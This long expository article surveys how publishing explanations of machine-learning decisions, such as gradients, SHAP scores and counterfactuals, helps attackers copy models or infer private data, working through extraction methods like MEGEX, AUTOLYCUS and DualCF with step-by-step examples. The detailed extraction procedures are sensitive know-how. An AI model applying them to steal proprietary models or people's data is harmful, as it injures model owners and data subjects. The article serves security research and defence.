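# How releasing explanations of an AI system's decisions can widen its attack surface

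## What counts as an explanation, and how could an attacker use one?

Explainable AI is machine learning research that tries to show people why a model produced a particular output. An explanation can be anything from an image with the important pixels highlighted to a sentence about what an applicant would have to change to get a different decision. Lenders, hospitals and regulators want explanations because modern models learn their rules from data, so there is no human-written logic to trace. Attackers can use the same information. A system's attack surface is all the points at which someone can extract information from it or influence its behaviour. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025) reviews 57 studies of the conflict between privacy and explainability, and describes explanation interfaces as an additional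 attack surface.

### One refused loan

Suppose a person with an income of £30,000 applies for a loan and is refused. The applicant, or an attacker posing as one, learns that the lender rejects this combination of income, debt and address, but not where the boundary between approval and refusal lies.

Now suppose the lender attaches two explanations to its decision. One is a list of feature scores, which measure how much each item contributed to the decision. The average applicant gets 610 points. This applicant lost 20 for income, lost 25 for existing debt and gained 5 for years at the same address, for a total of 570. The other is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a similar application that would have received a different decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the standard example, in which the lender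 would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been £45,000.

This gives an honest applicant a reason and a target, but an attacker can also use it to calculate parts of the model. Suppose the lender's model is a simple weighted sum and the average applicant earns £40,000. An income £10,000 below average lowered the score by 20 points, so each £1,000 is worth 2 points. If £45,000 is the lowest income that would have worked, the missing £15,000 is worth 30 points, so the pass mark is 30 points above the applicant's score and must be 600. The attacker has learned the exact weight on income and the pass mark from one application. An attacker who doesn't know the average income can send a second application that differs only in income and divide the change in the score by the change in income, because the average cancels out.

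Real models are seldom this simple, and only experiments can show how well the attack works on them. This kind of attack requires an accurate explanation, unlike another kind that researchers often discuss alongside it.

In the other kind of attack, the attacker falsifies the explanation. *A View on Vulnerabilites* (Pachl, Langer and colleagues) distinguishes these attacks on explanations from attacks that explanations enhance. In one of its examples, someone subtly alters a CT scan so that the diagnosis stays the same but the highlighted region moves, which could lead a radiologist to biopsy the wrong site. In another, an attacker changes the weights of a fraud-detection network so that its explanations make fraudulent payments look normal. Most of the falsification attacks surveyed in the paper require knowledge of the model's architecture and weights, so the likely attackers are insiders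 and developers. These attacks reduce faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects what the model actually does. The attacker in the loan example doesn't need to make the explanation less faithful and may interact with the lender's system only through the application form.

### Gradients and saliency maps

The most basic explanation is the gradient, which is a list of slopes, one for each input number. Each slope is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned the gradient into a picture. They began with a linear scorer, S(I) = wᵀI + b, where I is the image written as a list of pixel values. The size of each weight in w is the importance of the corresponding pixel. A deep network is not linear, so they approximated it around one image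 I₀ with a linear function whose weights are the derivative w = ∂S/∂I at I₀. A single backward pass computes all of these weights. For a grey image they took the absolute value of each slope, and for a colour image they took the largest absolute value among each pixel's three colour channels. The resulting grid is called a saliency map.

Those last steps discard the sign of each slope and, in a colour image, two of every three numbers, so a published picture gives an attacker less information than the gradient behind it. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) studied the raw gradient instead in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*. For a linear model f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩, the gradient is w for every input, so a single query (one request to the model or its explanation service) reveals the entire model.

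Simonyan and colleagues also interpret a large slope in the map as marking a pixel that needs to change least to affect the score most. They meant this as a clue to where the object is, but an attacker can use it to choose which pixels to alter so that the classifier gets the image wrong.

### LIME and SHAP

Gradients require access to the network's internals, at least for whoever computes them. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, needs only the model's answers. It makes many altered copies of one input, by deleting words from a text, say, or greying out patches of an image. It collects the model's prediction for each copy, gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and fits a small linear model g to the results. Formally, it looks for the g that minimises

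L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where L measures how badly g imitates the real model f near the input x, πₓ is the weighting by closeness, and Ω is a penalty on complexity, such as a cap on the number of words. In the example that Ribeiro and colleagues use, a model predicts flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for it and the absence of fatigue as evidence against.

The explanation holds only for inputs close to that one patient. Features that matter there may not matter elsewhere, so an attacker who wants to copy the whole model has to collect explanations for many different patients. Each explanation still carries a lot of information, though. Ribeiro and colleagues timed LIME with 5,000 altered copies per explanation, so each short list of weights summarised 5,000 of the model's answers.

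SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among the players who produced it. The procedure starts from the average prediction, reveals the applicant's features one at a time, and records how far the expected prediction moves at each step. Since the order can matter, it averages over every order (six of them for three features):

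φᵢ = average over all orders of [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

Here S is the set of features revealed before feature i. In practice, software estimates this average because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of scores of this additive kind satisfies three conditions. One condition is that the scores and the base value add up exactly to the model's output, which lets the reader see the whole decision accounted for. But if a lender publishes exact SHAP values and the base value while withholding the numerical credit score, anyone can calculate the credit score by adding them up.

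For a linear model with independent features, the formula simplifies to φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), the weight times the feature's distance from its average. The loan attacker rearranged this formula to find the weight. Someone who already knows the weight and the average can instead solve for xᵢ, the applicant's income. Allana and colleagues note that many commercial platforms that rent out machine learning models provide feature scores.

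### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the model returned score p because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned p′ had those variables had other values and everything else stayed constant. To find one, they hold the model fixed and search for a new input x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the desired outcome y′, and the second penalises distance from the real applicant x. The search raises λ until the outcome is close enough to y′. The result depends heavily on how the distance d is measured. Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes in all features, each divided by that feature's typical spread in the data, because this tends to alter only a few features. The applicant can then be given a short explanation, such as one about income, instead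 of a long list of tiny adjustments.

Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactuals partly as a way around corporate secrecy. Companies resist explaining their algorithms for fear of exposing trade secrets or helping people game the system, and a counterfactual tells an applicant only the minimum needed to change a decision. But a counterfactual is the nearest input that flips the decision, so by construction it lies at the decision boundary, the surface that divides approvals from refusals, which is what someone copying the model is trying to find. Wachter and colleagues also recommend giving people several counterfactuals, since an applicant who cannot raise their income may be able to reduce a debt, but each extra one reveals another point on the boundary.

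Counterfactual explanations resemble adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that the model gets them wrong. DeepFool, a well-known algorithm for making adversarial examples, looks for the smallest change to an image that changes the class the model assigns it. Wachter and colleagues call this "a counterfactual by a different name". The two differ in which changes they allow. Methods for fooling image classifiers mostly spread small changes over many pixels, and the result seems to lie slightly outside the space of real images. A counterfactual is of little use to a borrower unless it describes a person who could exist.

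### Explaining an agent: states, actions and policy summaries

A loan model makes one decision per applicant. An agent, such as a program that drives a car or plays a game, makes a long series of decisions, each of which changes the situation it faces next. Reinforcement learning trains such agents with rewards. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lays out the standard vocabulary.

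The state is the whole situation at one moment, including the car's position and speed, the road and the other traffic. The observation is the information about the state that reaches the agent. It may be incomplete, as when a lorry blocks a camera. An action is something the agent can do next, such as braking or changing lane. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. The value Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on.

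A policy summary describes how the agent behaves overall, through a selection of situations or a graph. The best-known method comes from Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*. It runs the agent in simulation and computes the importance of each state it meets, by a formula that *From Actions to Words* (2025) restates:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

A state's importance is the gap in value between the best available action and the worst. *I Don't Think So* (2021) illustrates this with a car at its motorway exit, where driving on means a long detour. If leaving is worth 100 and driving on is worth 60, the importance is 40. On an empty stretch where the two lanes are worth 100 and 99, it is 1. The algorithm keeps a list of limited length, drops the least important entry when a more important state appears, and stores the moments around each entry for context. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV,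 compares each new state with the most similar one already on the list, so that the summary does not fill up with similar states. Amir and Amir found that people judged agents' capabilities more accurately with these summaries than with baseline ones.

Critical states are those where the choice of action strongly affects the agent's final result, though Saulières notes that the exact definition varies between works. The formula above scores a state with five good actions and one disastrous one as high as a state with one good action and five disastrous ones. This matters to an attacker because the score measures how much someone could harm the agent's result by making it act wrongly, which is not quite the same as how hard the decision is.

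In Topin and Veloso's version of a policy graph, which Saulières describes, each node is a group of similar states with the action the agent takes there, and each arrow gives the probability of moving to the next group. The graph contains none of the network's parameters, but a reader can use it to work out what situation is likely to come next and what the agent will do in it.

A language model's reasoning trace, the intermediate steps it writes before its answer, is another kind of explanation, and producing it requires no separate method.

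### What "black-box" runs together

Security researchers usually sort attackers by what they know. Slides by Vassilev, on the website of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), show the scale as white-box, gray-box and black-box. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and read what comes back. The agency's fuller taxonomy, NIST (2025), lists the attacker's capabilities separately from the attacker's knowledge, and this separation is necessary for explanations.

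Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of survey in computer security), examined 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. They found the term "black-box" applied to services that have little in common. One returns only a label, another adds a counterfactual, and a third returns the full gradient. They therefore distinguish model knowledge, which is what the attacker knows about the parameters, architecture and training data, from interface disclosure, which is what the deployed system sends back. The table shows how much interface disclosure can vary while the parameters stay hidden.

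| The service returns | What the attacker gets for one input made of d numbers |
|---|---|
| Decision only | One label |
| Numerical score | One number |
| Feature scores | Up to d numbers, and with exact SHAP values and the base value also the score |
| Counterfactual | A second input, close to the decision boundary |
| Gradient | d slopes |

For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, d is 150,528. The bottom row describes the setting that Milli and colleagues studied, in which the attacker chooses an input and receives the model's output and its gradient at that input, but is never given the parameters. Neither "black-box" nor "white-box" fits this setting well, because the attacker receives more than the output but hasn't read the weights. For the linear model above, the gradient from one request reveals the weights, so hiding them makes no difference after that.

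The split also complicates query counts, which researchers use to measure how much effort an attack takes. Oksuz and colleagues point out that a single request for an explanation may set off many evaluations of the model on the server. Ribeiro and colleagues timed LIME with 5,000 samples per explanation. At that sample size, an attack counted as 100 queries may have drawn on half a million of the model's answers.

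### Five ways to obtain an explanation

An attacker can get hold of an explanation even if the service does not return one. Oksuz and colleagues identify five routes to an explanation, but the evidence is uneven. Most of the 25 studies they cover assume that the service answers the attacker directly, while insider access and published artefacts are each supported by only one study.

In the direct route, as in the loan example, the attacker sends the service an input and gets back an explanation of its decision. The operator has the most control over this route because it decides who may send inputs, how often, and how much detail the explanations contain.

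An attacker can also derive the explanation. LIME was built to work on any model that answers queries, so someone who can get predictions from the lender can run LIME themselves. They can also train an imitation of the lender's model and take gradients from that. Both methods still work if the lender switches off its explanation feature. The added risk of releasing an explanation is the increase in an attack's success due to the explanation alone, with everything else held fixed. That increase is smaller if the attacker could have produced much the same explanation unaided.

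An attacker can also use an explanation given to somebody else, for example by finding a screenshot of a credit report that a customer posted or by copying a database of reports. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack by Luo and colleagues in which the attacker first sends made-up inputs to a service to learn how features relate to Shapley values, then uses another customer's Shapley values to infer that customer's data. This can work even if the victim's record was never in the training set. Limits on queries do little here because the report itself is sensitive, so the lender has to guard it like any other personal file. Oksuz and colleagues ask researchers to name three parties in every such study: the caller who requests the explanation, the data subject whom it describes, and the adversary. In the loan example the attacker was all three, but here the customer is both the caller and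 the data subject, and the adversary is a stranger.

Some explanations are available only to insiders. Developers debugging a model can compute influence scores, which estimate how much each training record contributed to a given prediction. Cohen and Giryes used a record's influence on itself to work out whether it had been in the training data, an attack called membership inference. The calculation requires access to the model and its training information, so the attack is little evidence of what a member of the public could do with a web form.

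The last route is a published artefact that describes the model as a whole, such as a simplified decision tree that imitates it. Naretto and colleagues found that these simplified models can expose more about who was in the training data than the original does. Once the file is public, the owner can't limit access to it or withdraw it. The studies that Oksuz and colleagues collected cover prediction models, not agents, but a summary of an agent's policy in a product manual would offer attackers the same route, and they could use it without querying the agent.

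## How do saliency maps and feature scores help someone copy a model?

In model extraction, an attacker uses a target model's answers to build a copy of it. A customer with a copy of a company's model could stop paying for its predictions, and a loan applicant with a copy of the lender's model could test false applications in private until one passed. Attackers can extract a model without explanations, by sending it many inputs and training a new model on its predictions. Explanations can reduce the number of queries this takes, in the simplest case to one.

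### A model with two weights

The model f(x) = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1 has the gradient (2, −3) everywhere, so one gradient query at any point returns both weights. The output at the same point gives the constant. At x = (4, 1), for example, the output is 6 and the weighted inputs add up to 5, so the constant is 1. An attacker who sees only outputs needs three queries, for example at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), where the model returns 1, 3 and −2. A linear model with d inputs takes one query to copy with the gradient and d + 1 without it, so the gradient saves more queries when the model has more inputs.

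Now suppose the service drops the minus signs and divides by the largest value before releasing the explanation. It returns (0.67, 1), and the attacker learns only that the weight of x₂ is one and a half times the size of the weight of x₁. The models 2x₁ + 3x₂ and 200x₁ − 300x₂ would both give this explanation, whatever constant is added to either. The attacker still needs the model's outputs to find the signs, the scale and the constant. Three outputs are enough to recover this whole model without the explanation, so the explanation doesn't reduce the number of outputs the attacker needs.

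An attacker who only wants to copy decisions loses little without the scale. If the lender approves every applicant with a score above zero, then 4x₁ − 6x₂ + 2 approves the same people as the original. The signs matter much more, because in a copy with the wrong sign on debt, borrowing more would raise an applicant's score.

The one-query attack also works on logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. The gradient shrinks as the probability f(x) approaches 0 or 1, but the attacker can undo this by dividing the gradient by f(x)(1 − f(x)). According to Milli and colleagues, copying such a model with 784 inputs takes one query if the attacker receives the gradient and the output, and 784 queries if the attacker receives only the output.

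### Finding hidden units where the gradient jumps

A neural network's gradient varies from place to place, so one query is no longer enough. Milli and colleagues proved that an attacker can still recover a simple network exactly. Their network has h hidden units, each of which computes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it on if it is positive, or passes on zero if it isn't. This on-off rule has the name ReLU. The output is a weighted sum of the units:

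f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ max(Aᵢ · x, 0)

Here Aᵢ is the list of weights that unit i puts on the inputs, and wᵢ is the weight of that unit in the output. A unit adds wᵢAᵢ to the gradient only while it is on, so the gradient changes only where a unit switches on or off. For example, if f(x) = 2 max(x₁, 0) − 3 max(x₂, 0), the gradient at (−1, 1) is (0, −3) because only the unit for x₂ is on. At (1, 1) both units are on and the gradient is (2, −3). Subtracting the first gradient from the second gives (2, 0), the contribution of the unit for x₁.

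The algorithm looks for these jumps along a random line through the space of inputs. It compares the gradients at the two ends of a segment with the gradient at the midpoint, keeps a half whose end gradients differ, and repeats until the ends are so close that probably only one unit switches between them. The difference between the gradients at those ends is that unit's wᵢAᵢ, up to a sign, because the attacker can't yet tell whether the unit switched on or off. The search then moves along the line to the next jump. Once the search has found all h units, the attacker determines the signs by solving linear equations built from the outputs at 2h more points.

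With high probability this takes O(h log h) queries, so the number grows roughly in proportion to the number of hidden units, h, and doesn't depend on the number of inputs, d. Gradients help so much because each one gives the attacker many numbers at once. A network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden units has 78,500 weights. A gradient and an output together contain 785 numbers, so an attacker needs at least about 100 such queries, compared with about 78,500 if each query returns one number. In general, an attacker who sees only predictions needs a number of queries at least proportional to d × h. Later papers call these label queries.

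The theorem assumes exact gradients and outputs, a single hidden layer and no constant terms. It also requires the lists Aᵢ to be linearly independent, so the network can't have more hidden units than inputs. Milli and colleagues left open whether the result extends to deeper networks.

An attacker without access to gradients can estimate them by slightly changing one input feature at a time and measuring how the output changes. For a model with d input features, estimating a full gradient takes d + 1 predictions. Milli and colleagues show that their algorithm still works with these estimates, using about d times as many queries. So if a service returns precise numerical scores, an attacker can already copy this network, and releasing the gradient reduces the number of queries needed. For images, *Fully Exploiting Every Real Sample* (2024) describes a way to estimate gradients with fewer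 queries, in which the attacker alters whole patches of pixels at a time instead of single pixels.

### How much gradients save on real networks

For larger networks, Milli and colleagues trained a copy to match both the target's outputs and its gradients, instead of trying to recover the target exactly. The attacker had 10,000 unlabelled images from the same collection as the target's training data. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, copying a small convolutional network (a standard design for images) to 95% accuracy took 10 gradient queries or 1,000 prediction queries. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, copying the same design took 100 gradient queries or 10,000 prediction queries.

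For two deeper networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the queries needed for 75% accuracy only tenfold. A plausible reason is that deep networks divide the input space into much smaller regions, so a gradient at one image reveals little about how the model behaves at another. The benefit also depended on the attacker's guess about the model's architecture. Gradients still reduced the queries tenfold when the attacker used a VGG11 to copy a ResNet-18, but they helped very little when the attacker used a ResNet-18 to copy a VGG11.

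Gradients also made up for some of the data an attacker would otherwise need. When the attacker sent random noise instead of real digits, 10 gradient queries produced a copy with 84% accuracy, while 10,000 prediction queries produced one with 71%. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 50% with gradients and 11% with predictions, which is barely better than guessing among ten classes.

### Copying without any real data

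*MEGEX* (Miura, Shibahara and Yanai, 2022) describes an attacker who knows the format of the inputs but has no images. The attacker trains a second network, called a generator, alongside the copied model to turn random noise into images to use as queries. In each round, the attacker adjusts the generator so that the copy and the target disagree more on its images, then adjusts the copy so that they disagree less, which keeps training the copy on the inputs it handles worst.

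To adjust the generator, the attacker needs to know how the disagreement L would change if each pixel of an image x changed slightly. The disagreement depends on the copy's prediction ŷ and the target's prediction y, so by the chain rule

∇L(x) = (∂L/∂ŷ) ∇f̂(x) + (∂L/∂y) ∇f(x)

where f̂ is the copy and f the target. The attacker owns the copy and can calculate everything here except ∇f(x), the target's gradient. Earlier attacks without data estimated the missing part from extra predictions. MEGEX reads it from the explanation, which gives the generator the same training signal as full access to the target's weights would.

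The survey by Oksuz and colleagues reports figures from a 2024 version of the work. An earlier attack that used only predictions needed 20 million queries to produce a copy with 81.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10. MEGEX reached the same accuracy after 2.5 million queries and 91.61% after 20 million. Even 2.5 million queries is a lot of traffic, since at one query a second they take 29 days. At that rate, 20 million take more than seven months.

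The service in this attack also returns more detailed explanations than most outsiders are likely to get. Miura and colleagues define the explanation as the gradient of every class score with respect to every input number, which comes to 30,720 values per query for a CIFAR-10 image. In *AUTOLYCUS*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2023) reviewed commercial platforms and found that most of their explanation tools are for a model's developers, and that people who only query the model often get simpler explanations.

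### Smoothed and integrated gradients

Services that show gradients usually process them first to make the saliency map easier to read. SmoothGrad makes several copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and averages their gradients. Integrated gradients, which Google Cloud offers, averages the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies each average by the pixel's value.

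Miura and colleagues tested whether MEGEX still works after this processing and found that it depended on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, only raw gradients worked well. Copies made with SmoothGrad reached about 40% accuracy when it averaged 1 or 10 noisy versions and about 60% when it averaged 25, while copies made with integrated gradients reached about 40%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, SmoothGrad was nearly as useful to the attacker as the raw gradient, and only integrated gradients failed. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, every method succeeded, even using random images from an untrained generator, so we can't tell from that test whether explanations helped. Miura and colleagues conclude that harder datasets require more exact gradients.

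MEGEX also suggests that making an explanation easier for people to read may remove information that an attacker needs. Its CIFAR-10 results support this only in part, since more averaging in SmoothGrad produces a cleaner picture but also gave the attacker a better copy. Milli and colleagues found practically no difference between raw gradients and SmoothGrad for copying a model, even after tuning SmoothGrad to give the best-looking maps. The results may disagree because the two attacks use gradients differently. Milli's attacker already had real images and trained the copy to match the model's gradients. In MEGEX, the gradients guide a generator that makes the training images, so an error in the gradient can lead the copy to train on the wrong images.

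The poor result for integrated gradients is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. To recover the raw gradient, Miura and colleagues request explanations for an image and a very slightly scaled-up version of it, then divide the difference by the amount of scaling. They attribute the failure to deep networks, whose regions are so small that even this change can cross into another one. But by the definition of integrated gradients, the calculation gives each pixel's gradient multiplied by the pixel's value, and the published formula doesn't divide by that value. An attacker who corrected this might do better. Oksuz and colleagues' survey reports that the 2024 version found both kinds of processed gradient useful on Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, though less so on CIFAR-10.

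### Using feature scores to choose the next query

An attacker can use LIME and SHAP scores to choose which inputs to try next, although for most models the scores don't give exact slopes. AUTOLYCUS, an attack by Oksuz and colleagues, uses this idea against simpler models such as decision trees and logistic regression. The attacker sees the predicted label and the explanation, knows the type of model, the class names and each feature's permitted range, and starts with a few example records from each class.

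One of the datasets is for recommending crops from soil and weather measurements. The attacker sends a record with a humidity of 91.71, and LIME lists humidity among the three most important features and places the value in a range that starts at about 88.5. The attacker then changes only the humidity, to 88.49, so that it falls just outside that range, and queries the model again. SHAP doesn't give ranges, so the attacker has to choose a step size. With a step of 10, a potassium level of 9 could become 19 or −1, and the attacker discards −1 as impossible. The attacker queues each new record and limits how many to keep from each class so that common classes don't crowd out rare ones. When the queries run out, the attacker trains a copy on all the labelled records.

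The table compares some of the results with earlier attacks that recover a model exactly. Agreement is the share of test inputs on which the copy and the target give the same answer.

| Dataset and target | AUTOLYCUS queries | Agreement | Queries for exact recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, decision tree | 10 | 100% | 246 |
| Iris, logistic regression | 100 | 100% | 644 |
| Breast Cancer, logistic regression | 100 | 99.2% | Not reported |
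| Adult Income, logistic regression | 1,000 | 99.8% | 1,485 |
| Adult Income, decision tree | 1,000 | 93.7% | 18,323 |

The largest saving, on the Adult Income tree, comes with a worse copy, which disagrees with the target on about one input in sixteen. The exact attacks also had different access. The one on decision trees, for instance, needs the service to identify the branch each record ends up in. Some of these targets are also easy to copy. Iris contains only 150 flowers, and on Breast Cancer, training on the attacker's ten starting records with no queries gave a reasonable copy.

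How closely the copy matches the original also depends on how many features the attacker explores. On the Adult Income logistic regression, an attacker who used LIME and changed only the top-ranked feature never got past 77% agreement, while one who explored the top five reached 95% with 1,000 queries.

In a later re-test, Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *CUTPURSE*) measured 80.4% agreement on the crop logistic regression after 1,000 queries, averaged over ten separately trained targets, compared with nearly 100% in the original paper. They also point out that the original paper trained several copies of some targets and reported the one that scored best on the test data, which makes the attack look stronger than it would be in practice.

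Magara and colleagues also point out that LIME by default puts the edges of its ranges at the quartiles of its background data, regardless of what the model does there, so the AUTOLYCUS paper is wrong to call these edges decision boundaries. The edges help an attacker copy the model because they spread the queries over realistic values, and attackers could usually do about as well with quartiles from their own records.

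AUTOLYCUS fails on images. A single pixel means little by itself, and Oksuz and colleagues found that LIME and SHAP gave individual pixels equal scores, so the attacker had no reason to change one before another. They recommend using explanations of whole regions instead. Their survey describes an attack by Yan and colleagues that uses such explanations, either from LIME or from Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction. The attacker trains the copy to reproduce the target's explanations as well as its predictions. The attack needs no real data, and on CIFAR-10 and SVHN it produced more accurate copies than two earlier attacks that also needed none.

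## How do counterfactual explanations help someone copy a model?

A counterfactual gives an attacker a point at or near the boundary where the model's decision changes, while feature scores and gradients show how strongly each input affects the output. For the simplest models, an attacker can copy every decision using just one such point.

### Copying a linear rule from one answer

Suppose a linear classifier approves an application when 2x₁ + x₂ is at least 5. An attacker who doesn't know this rule submits (0, 0). The service refuses it and returns the nearest point it would approve, which is (2, 1) by straight-line distance. The shortest path from a point to a straight line meets the line at a right angle, and the weights of a linear model also point at right angles to its boundary. The step from (0, 0) to (2, 1) therefore gives the attacker the ratio of the weights, 2 to 1. Because (2,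 1) lies on the boundary, weights of 2 and 1 give a threshold of 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. The attacker still doesn't know the scale of the weights, but doesn't need it to copy the decisions.

The answer is less useful to the attacker if the service minimises the sum of the changes to the features. Raising x₁ by 2.5 is enough for approval, while raising x₂ alone would take 5, so the service returns (2.5, 0). The attacker learns one point on the boundary, and that x₁ counts for at least as much as x₂, but many lines meet both conditions. The rule x₁ ≥ 2.5, which ignores x₂, would have produced the same answer. Some counterfactual software, such as the package DiCE, lets the user mark features that can't change. If the attacker bars changes to x₁, the service returns (0, 5), and the two points together determine the boundary line.

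Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, proved results for linear models with any number of features, p. With straight-line distance, or any other smooth measure of distance, one exact counterfactual reveals the boundary. With the sum of changes, their method takes p + 1 counterfactuals, one more than the example needed, because it uses its first query to find the direction in which the service moves applicants. For a model with 23 features, using the sum of changes therefore raises the number of queries from one to 24. The distance that Wachter and colleagues recommended is of the second kind, so it reveals less about a linear model.

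Some researchers propose robust counterfactuals, which lie just beyond the boundary so that a small change in someone's circumstances doesn't undo the approval. Otto and colleagues found that these double the number of queries an attacker needs when distance is measured as the sum of changes, because the attacker also needs the decision for each starting point. This is weak protection, since a service that returns a counterfactual usually returns the decision with it. However, the proof assumes that the attacker knows how far beyond the boundary the counterfactuals lie.

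An attacker who can't choose the queries and only collects other people's refusal letters can still work out decisions about applicants whose letters they haven't seen. If (2.5, 0) is the nearest approved point to (0, 0), then the lender refuses everyone closer to (0, 0) than (2.5, 0) is. Otto and colleagues show how to calculate, from any collection of decisions and counterfactuals, which other applicants the lender is certain to approve or refuse.

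### Training a copy on counterfactuals

Most models have curved or jagged decision boundaries, so attackers usually train a copy instead of solving for the weights. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) were the first to study how counterfactuals help with this, in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*. Their attacker sends a set of records, receives a decision and a counterfactual for each, and trains a neural network on the records and counterfactuals, labelling each counterfactual with the opposite decision. No query depends on an earlier answer, so the attacker can send them all at once.

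The targets were small neural networks that predicted whether someone earns more than $50,000 (the Adult Income dataset), will reoffend (COMPAS) or will default on a credit card (Default Credit). The table shows agreement for an attacker who has records from the same source as the training data and knows the target's architecture.

| Dataset | 100 queries | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | Decisions alone |
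|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 89.0% | 92.1% | 94.2% | 81.3% (8,059 queries) |
| COMPAS | 87.1% | 91.3% | 92.9% | 71.4% (1,192 queries) |
| Default Credit | 97.1% | 97.9% | 98.6% | 88.5% (4,948 queries) |

The last column probably makes the explanations look more valuable than they are. The copy trained on decisions alone predicted the true outcome for 76.06% of people in Adult Income and 77.86% in Default Credit. About 76% of people in the first dataset earn $50,000 or less, and about 78% in the second don't default, so a program that gave everyone the more common answer would score about the same. That copy seems to have learned almost nothing, even from 8,059 decisions.

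An attacker with less data, who knew how each feature was distributed but not how the features were related, still reached about 93% agreement on Adult Income with 1,000 queries. One who knew nothing about the data and sent random records reached only 84% to 86%. Aïvodji and colleagues point out that this beats the 81.3% reached by the copy trained on decisions alone, but an attacker would get roughly 81.3% by never predicting a high income. Knowing the target's architecture made no significant difference.

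With counterfactuals, each query gives the attacker two labelled records instead of one. The two always have opposite labels, so the copy's training data includes plenty of examples of the rarer decision. Offering several different counterfactuals per applicant, as Wachter and colleagues recommend, strengthens the attack. When Aïvodji and colleagues had the service return three, five or seven counterfactuals per query on Adult Income, the copy agreed with the original model more often as the number increased.

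### Why the copied boundary shifts

The loan example shows a flaw in this way of training. The lender refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 and gives £45,000 as the counterfactual. A copy trained on these two points tends to put its boundary about halfway between them, at £37,500. It then approves applicants who earn between £37,500 and £45,000, whom the lender would refuse. This happens because the attacker has treated the counterfactual as an ordinary approved applicant, even though it lies right at the lender's boundary.

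*DualCF* (Wang, Qian and Miao, 2022) corrects this with a second request. The attacker sends the £45,000 application back to the service and asks what would turn the approval into a refusal. The answer is just under £45,000. The attacker then leaves out the original applicant and trains the copy on these two applications, which lie just on either side of the boundary. If the copy places its own boundary halfway between them, it is now in the right place.

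For a linear model, Wang and colleagues proved that one such pair gives 100% agreement, even if the service stops some way past the boundary. Suppose the service in the two-feature example overshoots the pass mark by one. From (0, 0) it returns (2.4, 1.2), which scores 6. The attacker sends that point back, and the service returns (1.6, 0.8), which scores 4. The midpoint, (2, 1), is exactly on the boundary, and the line through the two points gives the weights. The attacker doesn't need to know the margin, as long as it is the same in both directions.

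The researchers could not extend the proof to nonlinear models, so they tested the attack on small neural networks with two artificial datasets and three real ones, about credit and house prices. Averaged over 100 runs, copies made with DualCF, or with a variant that also trains on the original records, agreed with the target most often on all five datasets when queries were few. The gap closed as the number of queries grew, because enough decisions alone can train a good copy. Requiring counterfactuals to reach 90% confidence from the target, instead of 60%, made little difference, since a neural network's confidence becomes very high a short way past the decision boundary. On the real datasets, when queries were few, counterfactuals chosen by straight-line distance helped the attacker more than those chosen by the sum of changes, which fits the theory for linear models.

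DualCF only works if the service also explains approvals, and lenders have little reason to tell successful applicants how they could have failed. In *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, Dissanayake and Dutta (2024) designed an attack that needs only explanations of refusals. Ordinary training pushes the copy's score for each counterfactual towards 1 (certain approval), which moves the copy's boundary towards the refused applicants. Their attack penalises the copy only when it scores a counterfactual below 0.5, the score at the boundary. Training on the refused applicants still pushes the boundary away from them, so it settles near the counterfactuals.

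With 400 queries and explanations of refusals only, this raised agreement, compared with the training method of Aïvodji and colleagues, from 91% to 94% on Adult Income, from 92% to 96% on COMPAS, from 89% to 99% on Default Credit, and from 91% to 96% on HELOC, a set of records about home-equity loans. A lender that stops explaining approvals therefore blocks DualCF but still gives attackers enough information to make a good copy. Dissanayake and Dutta add that applicants could use the method for honest reasons, by pooling their refusals to estimate their chances before making a formal application that could lower their credit score.

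### How many counterfactuals a curved boundary takes

Dissanayake and Dutta also worked out how the error of a copy shrinks as the attacker collects more counterfactuals. They use the fact that, as in the linear example, the line from an applicant to the nearest counterfactual meets the boundary at a right angle, even when the boundary is curved. The attacker can therefore draw the flat surface that touches the boundary at that point. If the approved region is a disc, each counterfactual gives one straight line that touches the disc's edge. Several such lines enclose the disc in a polygon, which fits more tightly as the attacker adds lines. With more than two features, the enclosing shape is a polytope, the general name for a flat-sided solid.

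For a smooth approved region with no dents, the share of inputs on which the polytope and the target disagree shrinks at least as fast as

n^(−2/(d − 1))

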